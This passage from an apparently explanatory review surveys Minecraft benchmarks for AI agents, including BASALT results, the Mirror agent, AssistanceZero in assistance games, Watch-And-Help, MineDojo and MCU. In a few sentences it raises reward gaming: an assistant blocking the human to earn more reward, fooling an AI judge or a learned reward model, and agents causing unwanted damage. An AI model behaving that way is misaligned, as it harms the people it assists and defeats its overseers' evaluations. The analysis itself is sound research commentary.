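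GoUp, the winner, divided each task into parts that its members could program and parts that needed machine learning. All its agents walk around, search for a target and then carry out the task. For the house, this works as follows:

1. A version of VPT, trained further on the cave demonstrations, moves the agent around.
2. An image network looks for flat ground. The team had labelled 10,000 images to train it.
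3. A script checks the ground by moving the agent and comparing the images before and after. If necessary, it digs or places blocks to level the site, and if that fails it sends the agent elsewhere.
4. Fixed sequences of actions build the pillars, walls and door, while another program finds straight lines in the image and uses them to keep the agent facing the right way.

UniTeam's agent uses demonstrations more directly, by finding the recorded moment most similar to its current situation and repeating what the player did next. VPT turns each short run of images into a list of numbers, and the distance between two situations is the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers. The agent copies the player's actions until this distance grows too large or 128 steps (6.4 seconds) have passed, then searches again. This method needs no reward function or explicit representation of the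 task. It works as long as players in similar situations had the same goal that the agent should pursue now.

Voggite, which came third, improved the cloning baseline by giving more weight to rare but important actions. It also hard-coded some knowledge of the task, for example that after pouring the water, the agent should start climbing down the mountain to take the picture.

The table shows the judges' ratings, including those of the two human experts and the random agent.

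| Agent | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human expert | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Other human expert | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
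| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Random actions | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

The text of the 2022 report gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, but GoUp's four task scores average 0.73, which is also the figure in BEDD. On this scale, GoUp scored 55 per cent of the way from random actions to the best human, and the cloning baseline scored 27 per cent of the way.

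Most of GoUp's lead came from the waterfall and house tasks, where scripts did the building. In the cave task, which involves no building, UniTeam was ahead. The judges' more detailed answers in BEDD suggest that GoUp's agent could reach areas where caves were likely but often failed to find the cave. Milani and colleagues think the agent's cave detector may have been the weak point.

KAIROS and KABasalt came closest to what the organisers had hoped for. KAIROS dropped its state machine and combined IQ-Learn with a reward model trained on people's comparisons of videos of the agent. KABasalt also aimed to learn a reward from comparisons, and spent much of its effort making VPT work with existing software for doing so. Both won research prizes, but neither beat the cloning baseline. The gaps of 0.04 and 0.06 are too small to show that either was worse, but the results give no evidence that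 learning a reward helped. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that a team could place high on the leaderboard without following the purpose of the competition, and that KAIROS did not place high even though it had followed that purpose.

### Could hand-written rules solve the tasks?

When the organisers announced the benchmark in 2021, before the first competition, one reader objected that they allowed hand-written reward functions and heuristics (rules of thumb that a programmer builds into the agent). He could imagine making a waterfall without any machine learning, though it would take a lot of work. He worried that such methods might do well on BASALT but be useless for more complicated tasks. He would have preferred a test in which the designers did not know the task in advance and the agent had to learn it entirely from demonstrations or a description.

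Rohin Shah replied that designers of real AI systems know what their systems are for, so a realistic test should let them use that knowledge. He was less sure about heuristics than about reward functions, and conceded that the four tasks might be simple enough for heuristics to solve. The organisers had already rejected a couple of tasks for that reason. But he predicted that heuristics would not be enough unless someone spent longer on them than it would take to build a system that learned from demonstrations.

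The results partly support each of them. Teams that relied partly on scripts won in both years. On the house-building task, GoUp scored 1.11 and no other program scored above 0.04. Hand-written rules were therefore by far the best available method for the task the organisers considered hardest, which is the kind of outcome the critic feared.

GoUp still scored less than half as high as either human expert on the house task, and its score on the pen task was much further behind. It also relied on learning as well as rules. Its detectors needed about 26,000 labelled images, and its agent walked using a network that had learned from tens of thousands of hours of video. As Shah predicted, rules did not solve the tasks in either competition, but no learning method did either.

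His exception for very large efforts is harder to assess. To test it, someone would have to record the hours one team spent on its rules and the hours another spent on an equally good learning system. In 2022, no learning system built houses as well as GoUp's system did, so this comparison wasn't possible. The effort behind VPT should probably count too, and both kinds of team benefited from it.

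Testing on unknown tasks, as the critic suggested, remains the better way to measure task inference. Organisers could ask teams to submit their training code first, then choose a new task and give the code only demonstrations and human feedback. GoUp's sequence for building a door would be of little use if the new task were to plant a garden, whereas Obsidian's or UniTeam's method could at least be applied to the recordings.

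### Mirror: learning the task from video alone

In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues at MIT reported results on the BASALT tasks for Mirror, their agent that follows video plans. A large video model (the planner) shows what should happen next, and a smaller network (the action model) finds the key presses and mouse movements to make it happen.

1. The planner trains on about 2,900 hours of recorded Minecraft play and then on the recordings of one BASALT task. It sees only the images, without the players' actions or a description of the task.
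2. During play, the planner looks at the last 8 seconds and generates a video of the next 1.6 seconds.
3. The action model guesses which actions would produce the planned images. The software adds some random variation and carries out the result in the game.
4. The action model trains on what actually happened. Even a failed attempt is a correct example of what those actions do.
5. The planner makes a new plan from wherever the agent has ended up.

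If the plan shows a block breaking but the agent only looks at the block, the planner keeps generating nearly the same video. Eventually a random variation breaks the block, and the action model learns from that success. On the BASALT tasks, Mirror needed only 5 hours of game time (360,000 steps) for this practice.

A recording does not show when a player presses Escape to end an episode. Ryu and colleagues therefore trained the planner to generate a grey screen at that moment, so that the planner could also decide when the agent had finished.

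The table shows how often each agent succeeded. "Cloning" is VPT trained further on the task demonstrations. Ryu and colleagues group the Minecraft agents STEVE-1, GROOT, JARVIS-VLA and OpenHA as vision-language-action models, which turn images and a task specification into actions.

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, self-taught actions | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
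| Mirror, actions learned from players | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| STEVE-1, GROOT and OpenHA (each) | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VIPER | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

According to Ryu and colleagues, Mirror was the first agent to make and photograph a waterfall through learned behaviour alone. GoUp's successes on that task and the two village tasks came from programmed sequences. VIPER, like Mirror, learns from video without the players' actions, but it rewards the agent more when its images look like something the video model would predict. The agent trained this way never succeeded, and Ryu and colleagues report that it struggled even to learn Minecraft's controls.

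The evaluation used 11 worlds per task, so one success changes the success rate by about 9 percentage points. Mirror found a cave in nine worlds and UniTeam in seven, a difference that could easily be luck. On the waterfall task, Mirror succeeded four times and UniTeam never did, which is stronger evidence of a difference. If the two agents were equally good and four of their 22 attempts succeeded, all four would be Mirror's about 4.5 per cent of the time. Training the action model on players' actions added one success on each of these two tasks, which is too little to show that the training helped.

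The claim in the paper's abstract that Mirror outperforms methods with hand-engineered task knowledge holds against GoUp only on caves. The two agents tied on waterfalls, and GoUp did better on pens and houses. Over all four tasks, GoUp succeeded in 20 of 44 attempts and Mirror in 13. The table better supports the claim in the body of the paper that Mirror beats every method without hand-written heuristics.

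The comparison with the 2022 entries is also uneven because those teams had fewer resources. They had to train all four agents within four days on a single graphics processor, an older model far less powerful than today's, and could add at most 30 megabytes of their own data and models. Mirror's planner has 14 billion parameters, and its general Minecraft training alone took about 4,700 processor-hours on modern hardware. The table shows that the newer system does better at caves, but its size may explain part of the difference.

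### What the planner has to infer

Mirror's planner determines what to do, and its action model determines how to do it. The action model never receives any information about the task, so any difference between an agent that looks for caves and one that makes waterfalls has to come from the planner. This makes some failures easier to diagnose than those of the example agent of 2021, which might have learned the wrong task or merely lacked the skill to make a waterfall. With Mirror, an experimenter can watch a video of the plan. If the video shows water pouring from a bucket and the agent stands still, the action model is at fault. If it shows a walk to a natural waterfall, the planner has learned the wrong task.

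Ryu and colleagues trained a separate version of the planner on each task's recordings, so it still does not have to choose among the four tasks. In another experiment, they used a single planner and gave it a short text instruction, such as to chop down a tree. The agent succeeded in 64 per cent of attempts across ten simple tasks in two new worlds. Because the text states the goal, this experiment tests whether the agent can follow an instruction.

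A no-feedback baseline would be a useful addition. Before training on any BASALT recordings, the planner is trained on thousands of hours of people playing Minecraft, and Minecraft players often go into caves. Running the agent with the planner from before BASALT training would show how many of its nine caves it would have found anyway. That agent would probably make few waterfalls, so the waterfall task is likely to give better evidence of what Mirror learned from the demonstrations.

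### Fixed criteria in place of judges

Ryu and colleagues used objective success criteria instead of asking people to judge the videos. They say they did this to make the comparison fair. An agent succeeds at the cave task if it enters a cave or a ravine, and at the waterfall task if it places the water and ends the episode with the waterfall in view. For Mirror, running out of time on the waterfall task counts as taking the picture.

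The quoted task description asks for a "beautiful" waterfall and an "aesthetic" picture of it, but neither quality affects the score. The paper shows pictures of Mirror's waterfalls and describes them as similar to those that people make, but nobody rated them. It does not give the criteria for pens and houses, so it is unclear whether GoUp's 91 per cent required a house in the style of the village or just a house.

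For caves, the simpler, fixed criterion may lose little, because whether an agent has found a cave is mostly a matter of fact. It ranks the 2022 agents in nearly the same order as the judges did, with UniTeam first, GoUp second, and KAIROS and the cloning baseline behind them. Waterfalls are different, because BEDD's judges also marked GoUp down for badly chosen places and poor pictures. Requiring the waterfall to be in view catches some of these failures, but it can't distinguish a good picture from a bad one.

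A pass mark also doesn't distinguish between agents that fail. UniTeam, KAIROS and the cloning baseline all score zero on the animal pen, though the judges rated UniTeam highest of the three. A developer would want to know if one failed agent had built most of a fence while another had wandered off.

BEDD's rules require human judges for a final evaluation, so Mirror does not yet have a score that meets them. The 2022 ranking appears to be the latest in which people judged the agents. The average agent in that ranking took part in about 360 comparisons, which cost just under $5 each. Adding Mirror with the same number of comparisons would cost only about $1,750.

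## Helping a builder whose goal is unknown

A BASALT agent works alone, and its designers know whether it should be finding a cave or building a house. An assistant that joins someone who is already building must work out what house the person has in mind while helping to build it. If the assistant waits until it is sure, the person will have done most of the work, but if it guesses too early, someone will have to remove its mistakes.

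### One reward, known to one player

An assistance game is a formal version of this situation. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the quantity that both players try to maximise as

J = E[Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ)]

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t^H and a_t^R are the actions of the human and the assistant, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over many games. θ is the goal, such as the blueprint of a house. The human knows θ, while the assistant knows only what has happened so far.

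The human's actions both advance the work and reveal the goal. The assistant earns reward only for improving the result, not for guessing the goal correctly, so it can start on whatever the likely goals have in common and leave the rest until it knows more.

Laidlaw and colleagues consider assistance games safer than training an assistant on people's approval. A person who is fooled will approve of bad work, but the reward in an assistance game depends on the real goal. That reward still has to be calculated during training. For a house, a program can compare the result with the blueprint. For chat assistants, they propose using a second language model to judge whether the task was done. An assistant might learn to fool that judge too, but they expect it to have less incentive to do so than it would with a person, because the judge would be as capable as the assistant and would know the task.

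The idea dates from 2014, when Fern and colleagues described it under another name. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, studies before theirs used fewer than 20 possible goals, which is less than 4.4 bits of uncertainty.

### The building game

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG) is a simplified copy of Minecraft that can run about 100 times as fast as the original. It can also connect to the real game so people can take part. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, break a block, or place a block of a chosen type at a chosen position.

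Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 possible actions. Placing and breaking account for only 12,100 of these, so the total seems to include giving blocks to the other player, which is useful only in a version of the game with limited supplies. Most actions are impossible at any given moment, for instance because the position is out of reach.

The target houses come from CraftAssist, an earlier project in which people built any house they liked in Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down many of the houses to fit within 9 by 8 by 8 blocks and kept a separate set for testing. The reward for a step is

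R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

where d is the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current structure into the target, and s′ is the state after the step. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but a correct action earns +1 only if they are this way round.) A wrong block costs a point, and removing it earns the point back. The lasting cost is the delay, because the discount factor of 0.95 makes later progress worth less.

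Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at about 10⁴⁰⁰. If all were equally likely, the assistant would start with log₂ 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 1,329 bits of uncertainty. The real uncertainty is much lower because houses have level floors and straight walls, and three stone blocks in a row make it very likely that the fourth is stone too.

Even so, no program can apply Bayes' rule by checking the goals one by one. At a billion goals per second, this would take 10³⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A program could search the much shorter list of training houses, but that list does not include the test houses.

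### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO could easily build a house when it had the blueprint, so its difficulties as an assistant came from not knowing the goal. A program that imitated human builders took the human's place in both training and testing. The table shows averages over 1,000 test episodes. "Human actions" is the number of blocks that the simulated human placed or broke.

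| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search in the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

PPO evaluates an action by the rewards that follow it. In this game, those rewards also depend on what the human does, and even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks loses points. For example, if one guess in ten is right, each attempt earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average. The assistant therefore learns to build almost nothing, which stops it from finding out which guesses are good.

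The best version of PPO had no memory, received extra training in choosing the right type of block, and earned reward only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because it may earn more reward by preventing the human from placing any.

### Predicting the goal and planning with it

The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which works through possible sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero can use the rules of the game to determine what each move leads to and which positions win. A building assistant isn't told the human's next action or which blocks belong in the house, so AssistanceZero predicts both.

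1. A network with a memory reads the history of the game. For each position in the grid, it estimates the probability of each type of block in the finished house. It also predicts the human's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the future reward.
2. The search tries a promising assistant action and draws a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out how the grid would change and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals.
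4. It continues in this way until it reaches a situation that it has not examined before. The network's estimate for that situation then updates the value of the actions that led there.
5. After 100 such simulations, or 20 in the tests, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often.
6. Training compares the network's predictions with the true blueprint, the human's real actions and the rewards received. It also adjusts the network's suggestions to match the choices made by the search.

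Suppose the network gives a position a 70 per cent chance of holding stone in the finished house and a 30 per cent chance of being empty. Placing stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the chance of stone were 40 per cent, the same action would lose 0.2 on average, and the assistant would do better to work elsewhere until it learned more.

The network needs only 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities because it treats each position separately, so it leaves out how the positions depend on one another. If a wall is equally likely to be all stone or all wood, every position in it gets 50 per cent for each, just as it would if the wall were a random mixture. This omission matters little when the assistant is choosing a single block. Once the human has placed some stone, the network can raise the probability of stone along the whole wall.

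Step 6 also helps to explain the advantage over PPO. AssistanceZero can learn about a house from an episode in which it places no blocks, because the network receives the blueprint afterwards, during training. Switching off the search in the test made no difference, so the search matters mainly during training. In a separate experiment, however, an assistant without memory contributed nothing, although it could still see every block and which player had last changed it.

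Some of the 27 per cent may not be evidence of task inference. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately chose a game in which some kinds of help, such as digging a foundation, require little knowledge of the goal, while others, such as adding decorations, require a lot. An assistant that knew what houses usually look like might do some of the work without paying attention to the human. The results don't show how much, because they include no assistant that couldn't observe the human's actions. Other researchers could test this, because the public code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, comes with the houses and instructions for training new assistants.

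### A stand-in for the human

AssistanceZero trains for millions of steps, far too many for a real person to take part in, so it needs a simulated partner. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans. They recorded five people over 18 building sessions, in half of which the person built alone and in half of which an experienced player helped. Three of the simulated humans learned from these recordings by behavioural cloning. Three more added tree search to the cloned behaviour to favour actions that were both useful and typical of people. The other two learned to build by reinforcement learning, without human data.

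The table compares four of them with real people building alone. The second column converts the published prediction errors into a typical probability for the action a person actually took, assuming the errors use natural logarithms.

| Simulated human | Probability of the real action | Built after 5 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 in 205,000 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 1 in 940 | 97% | 100% |
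| Cloning | 1 in 7 | 17% | 71% |
| Cloning with search | 1 in 7 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The models trained only on reward build much faster than people and predict people's actions poorly. The cloned model predicts well but builds too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulate. Adding search corrects its speed with little loss of accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each simulated human and tested each assistant with all eight simulated humans. The assistants trained with the two reward-trained builders did worst, and those trained with cloning plus search did best.

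They then compared AssistanceZero, the best assistant, with two trained by imitation. One learned to predict the builder's next action from 10,000 simulated episodes with the blueprint removed, and acted when it was confident, much like autocomplete. The other received further training on the recordings of the experienced player helping. On average, the simulated human needed 245 actions to complete 90 per cent of a house without an assistant. The imitation-trained assistants reduced this to 240 and 241 actions, while AssistanceZero reduced it to 179 and raised completion to 92.6 per cent.

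The comparison was unequal because the second imitator learned from only nine sessions of helping, while AssistanceZero practised for about 8 million steps. The result shows that practice with a simulated human can make up for a lack of recorded help, but it is weaker evidence against imitation with plentiful data. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test an assistant trained on human preferences. They thought its actions would be too hard to judge one at a time, because more than half are movements and nobody can easily say whether a step to the left is better than a step up.

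### Sixteen people and their assistants

The final assistant also worked with 16 real participants. Each received a different test house, shown in the game as a transparent blueprint that only they could see. After a practice round alone, each participant built the same house four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the second imitation-trained assistant and with a human expert. The order varied between participants, because people get faster at building a house they have built before. Nobody told them what kind of assistant they had.

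With AssistanceZero, participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). The paper shows the size of the reduction only in a plot. On average, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

The best evidence that the assistant inferred the task is how it responded to corrections. In one video from Laidlaw and colleagues, it had built the walls one block too high. The participant broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helped remove the others. It could not have worked out the right height for these walls from general knowledge of houses.

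The study is less informative about goals people choose for themselves, because each participant copied a complete blueprint. Someone building their own house may start with a vague idea and change it halfway through.

### Watch-And-Help

An earlier benchmark, *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020), separates working out the goal from helping with it. An agent called Bob watches a simulated person, Alice, do some housework once, then joins her in a different apartment and helps her achieve the same goal. Two of the simulator's seven apartments appear only in the Help stage of the tests.

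A goal consists of two to eight conditions, such as two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table. The 30 types of condition are grouped into five activities: setting the table, putting away groceries, preparing a meal, washing dishes, and reading with a snack. Bob trains on 1,011 tasks and is tested on two sets of 100. The first set uses new combinations of conditions from a single activity, and the second mixes conditions from two activities.

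On the single-activity test, 85 per cent of the conditions Bob inferred were correct, and he found 96 per cent of Alice's actual conditions. When he was given her actions instead of the changing state of the rooms, both figures rose to 99 per cent. One demonstration therefore leaves little doubt about the goal if the agent already knows the 30 types of condition. On the mixed tasks, the figures fell to 68 and 64 per cent. Puig and colleagues explain that the network had overfitted to the combinations it saw in training.

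In the second stage, a planning program received the true goal, the inferred goal or a random one. With the true goal, the planner also used Alice's plan to avoid duplicating her work. The inferred-goal and random-goal conditions differed only in the information about the goal, so comparing them shows how much the inference contributed. The planner helped when it had the true or the inferred goal. With a random goal, it hindered Alice, often undoing her work, and their goals conflicted in 40 per cent of episodes.

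Moderately wrong inferences could also do harm. On the mixed tasks, Alice finished within the 250-step limit 95.4 per cent of the time alone, but only 88.6 per cent of the time with Bob. On average he still sped her up, by the equivalent of cutting a job from 121 steps to 100.

Puig and colleagues then had 12 people play Alice in 90 trials, and the three helpers ranked in the same order as before. People coped better with the random-goal helper than the simulated Alice did. When Bob kept moving a wine glass to the dishwasher, the simulated Alice kept moving it back to the table, and neither stopped. A human player left the glass until everything else was done, then returned to it and finished the task.

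Bob settles on a goal before he starts helping and does not revise it. *NOPA* (2023) removes this restriction in an online version, where the helper infers the goal while working. *MindZero* (2026) uses a similar test on a small grid, where the human wants to put together two blocks of particular colours. It measures how much sooner the human finishes with help, so the helper saves less time if it waits too long or commits early to the wrong pair.

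### What the assistant knows in advance

An ideal learner in MBAG would use Bayes' rule to infer the goal, with a prior over goals from the training houses and the likelihood of each action under each goal from the simulated human. The experimenters supply both, and the assistant can fail with a real person if either is wrong.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises that what an action reveals depends on the human's whole policy, including what the human would have done with a different goal. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a wall is too high, and then the human breaks a block at the top. In the assistant's model, people do this 30 per cent of the time when the wall is too high and 1 per cent of the time when it is right. The probability that the wall is too high rises to

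0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.88

and the assistant starts removing the top row. But perhaps this person often breaks blocks by accident, and would do so 10 per cent of the time even if the wall were right. The correct probability is then only 0.43, and the assistant is probably tearing down a good wall.

The study with 16 people is somewhat reassuring, because the assistant helped them even though its simulated human was based on only five other people. A later paper, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), tests the problem more directly with assistants that can ask questions. The assistant's model of the user deliberately differs from the one that plays the user in the test, so the assistant can't succeed merely by knowing exactly how its test partner behaves.

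*InteractiveWorld* (2026) compares four recent AI models with three people in the human role, and finds that assistants pass about as often with the models as with the people. For one assistant examined in more detail, the models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with one another. Three people are too few to show much about unusual users.

Another approach makes assumptions about how both players learn. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play repeatedly, and proves that their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best joint strategy would earn. The guarantee requires the human to follow a suitable learning algorithm too. The computing time also grows with the number of hidden states, so the method would be impractical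 if each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses counted as a separate state.

The prior over goals has been tested less thoroughly. MBAG's test houses are new to the assistant but come from the same collection as the training houses, so the results don't show how it would help someone building a bridge. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) raises a similar concern that robots that correct a user's individual movements may struggle with tasks unlike those in their training. It describes an alternative called CASPER, in which a vision-language model infers from how the user steers the robot which object they want to handle and how. Such a model's training data covers far more human activities than any set of houses. CASPER also waits for confirmation before the robot takes over, so the user can reject a wrong guess.

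## Large collections of Minecraft tasks

BASALT has four tasks, and people judge every attempt. Researchers who wanted to test agents on thousands of Minecraft tasks needed a way to write and score them with less human work.

### MineDojo and a reward learned from captions

*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes 3,141 tasks, each described in English. For the 1,581 programmatic tasks, a function reads the game state and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Fan and colleagues generated these tasks from templates that vary the terrain, equipment and quantities. Each requires the agent to survive for a number of days, gather or make materials, obtain progressively better tools, or fight.

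The other 1,560 are creative tasks, such as racing on the back of a pig, and have no such function. The team wrote 216 of these, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and got 302 from the language model GPT-3.

To reward an agent without a function for each task, Fan and colleagues trained a network called MineCLIP on narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube.

1. They paired short stretches of video with what the player was saying at the time.
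2. The network learned to give a high score to a matching pair of video and text, and a low score to a mismatched one.
3. In the game, the network compares 16 frames of the agent's view with the task description. The agent receives the score as its reward.

An agent trained this way succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts to hunt a cow, compared with 48 per cent for an agent trained on a hand-written reward. It succeeded in only 8 per cent of attempts to hunt a sheep, compared with 42 per cent for the other agent. Agents rewarded only for success almost never completed either task, so the frequent rewards from MineCLIP helped. The comparison is rough because results varied widely between the three training runs.

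On two creative tasks, laying carpet and digging a hole, the agent scored 98 and 92 per cent. But MineCLIP was used both to train the agent and to judge its success on these tasks, so an agent could have passed by finding a view that MineCLIP misclassified as carpet. Fan and colleagues report good agreement between MineCLIP and human judges on a subset of the tasks, but this is weaker evidence for videos from an agent trained to raise the MineCLIP score than for ordinary videos.

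MineCLIP is a reward learned from the commentary of many YouTube players. That commentary can teach the network what laying carpet usually looks like, but not where a particular person wants the carpet.

### MCU and its generated scenes

In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that MineDojo's list contained duplicates and tasks they considered impossible even for people, such as building a life-sized replica of "your house". An agent could attempt this task if it had information from the owner, such as a description of the house or corrections to the first walls it built. Removing such tasks makes a suite easier to score, but it also removes some of the tasks that depend most on finding out what someone wants.

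MCU (Minecraft Universe) consists of atomic tasks, each defined only by its goal, such as "mine stone". The version presented in 2025 has 3,452 tasks, which come from earlier benchmarks, the Minecraft wiki, the game's data, and brainstorming with experts and language models. Experimenters can combine tasks using "and" or "or", and can add conditions such as "bare-handed". There are about 6 million possible pairs of tasks, though many would make little sense.

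The language model GPT-4o turns each goal into a playable scene.

1. It chooses the landscape, weather, nearby animals and the agent's equipment. It provides more materials than necessary because it is unreliable at counting.
2. It checks its own work for mistakes, such as a sheep hunt with only cows.
3. The software runs the scene in the game and returns any error messages, so that GPT-4o can correct them.

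The same goal can be easy or hard, depending on the agent's equipment and surroundings. In one sheep-hunting task, the agent has a diamond sword and the sheep is five blocks away. In another, the agent has a wooden sword, the sheep is farther away, and there are wolves nearby.

GPT-4o also does the scoring. Before the test, it writes criteria for each task under six headings, such as progress, use of materials and creativity. It then scores each attempt under these headings, using frames from a video. Zheng and colleagues report 91.5 per cent alignment with human ratings. In a trial with 30 samples, the automatic system was about eight times cheaper and five times faster than human raters.

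That figure is high, but it measures agreement with onlookers, since no person asked for these tasks. GPT-4o and a human rater may agree that a decorated cave looks nice even if the cave's owner would have hated it. GPT-4o also writes the scene, the criteria and the score, so a single misunderstanding can affect all three.

The generated scenes can also reveal the goal. In the cave task, the agent starts with torches, poppies, flower pots, item frames and red dye, which suggest decoration even without the sentence describing the task. Running the agent without that sentence would show how much it can infer from the equipment.

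### The dispute over quality

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHA*, object that the tasks in MineDojo and MCU are usually generated by language models and so cannot guarantee a fair and stable success rate. They designed and checked every task in their own tests by hand, and report nearly 1,000 tasks in one place and over 800 in others.

Most of MineDojo's tasks did not come from a language model. GPT-3 supplied 302 of the 3,141, or about 10 per cent, and templates supplied half. Reliance on a language model is a greater concern in MCU, where GPT-4o sets up every scene. If the only sheep is stuck behind a wall, we learn nothing about the agent from its failure.

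*MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun et al., 2026) measured how often generated tasks are faulty. A language model chained together up to four of MCU's atomic tasks, built a scene and wrote the scoring rules. People who checked the results passed 44 per cent of 461 tasks when one model did everything, and 78 per cent of 1,039 when several copies of the model shared the work and criticised one another. In the second setup, the pass rate fell from 89 per cent for single tasks to 66 per cent for chains of four. The final benchmark contains only the 813 tasks that passed.

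These figures support Wang and colleagues' worry about unchecked tasks, but they can't be applied directly to MCU because its tasks are mostly shorter. They also suggest a compromise in which models write the tasks and people reject the bad ones.

Before they started, Ju and colleagues also cut the 3,382 atomic tasks in their copy of MCU to 1,497. They wanted to test general reasoning, so they removed tasks that depend on rules specific to Minecraft, such as its crafting recipes.

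Checking tasks by hand makes them fairer, but a stable success rate also requires enough attempts at each task. Wang and colleagues ran most tasks as few as three times. With three attempts per task, an agent that succeeds half the time will score either 0 or 100 per cent on about a quarter of tasks by luck alone. Averages over hundreds of tasks are much steadier, so only they are safe to compare.

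### What the success rates measure

The table shows average success rates on the hand-checked tasks, as reported in *GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). *GROW* calls the test set MCU, but its figures for earlier agents match those in OpenHA, so the two papers presumably use the same set. Embodied tasks involve walking to a block and mining it, and menu tasks involve crafting or smelting. Game-TARS is a general game-playing model.

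| Agent | Embodied | Menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT (no instruction) | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| STEVE-1 | 8.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 30.0% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| OpenHA | 30.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
| Game-TARS | 50.4% | 39.1% | 38.1% |
| GROW | 59.6% | 68.4% | 49.0% |

VPT, the network that many BASALT teams started from, cannot read instructions, so its row is a rough no-feedback baseline. It rarely succeeds, which suggests that the scenes alone don't lead an agent to the goal. But STEVE-1, a version of VPT trained to follow instructions, does hardly better, so the lack of instructions may not be why VPT fails.

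The results for GROW suggest that skill is the main obstacle. Wu and colleagues took an agent trained on demonstrations and had it practise eight tasks, rewarding it whenever the game confirmed success. Its success rate on menu tasks it had not practised rose from 21 to 68 per cent. Eight tasks are too few to teach an agent what hundreds of other instructions mean, so it probably already understood many of them and learned to carry them out. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the agent recognising items better and following the steps of crafting and smelting more reliably.

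The experiments in OpenHA support the same conclusion. One of its agents could only give itself orders such as "go forward" or "turn left". It killed a sheep in nearly every attempt but failed every menu task, because it could not point at an item.

MCU describes each of its 3,452 tasks in words, so it mainly tests how widely an agent's skills apply. If an agent instead had to discover which of these tasks a person wanted, it would face up to 11.8 bits of uncertainty.

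MineExplorer leaves more for the agent to work out, because its instructions omit necessary steps, such as making a tool before mining a block. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, completed 78 per cent of the single tasks but only 24 per cent of the chains of tasks. Even so, an agent could work out the missing steps from facts about the world, without knowing anything about the person who gave the instruction.

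### What a sentence leaves out

Instructions in words are also human input, however, and people leave a lot out of them. Someone who asks for stone presumably doesn't want it taken from a neighbour's wall, and a person asking for mutton may own the sheep in the pen but not the ones in the village. Following such instructions well requires the same kind of knowledge about people that MAGICAL tests with coloured blocks.

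These suites rarely check whether an agent causes unwanted damage while completing a task. A function that counts the stone in the agent's inventory gives a full score even if the agent got the stone by demolishing a wall. GPT-4o might lower the score if its criteria covered the demolition, but it generates those criteria itself by predicting what a person would mind.

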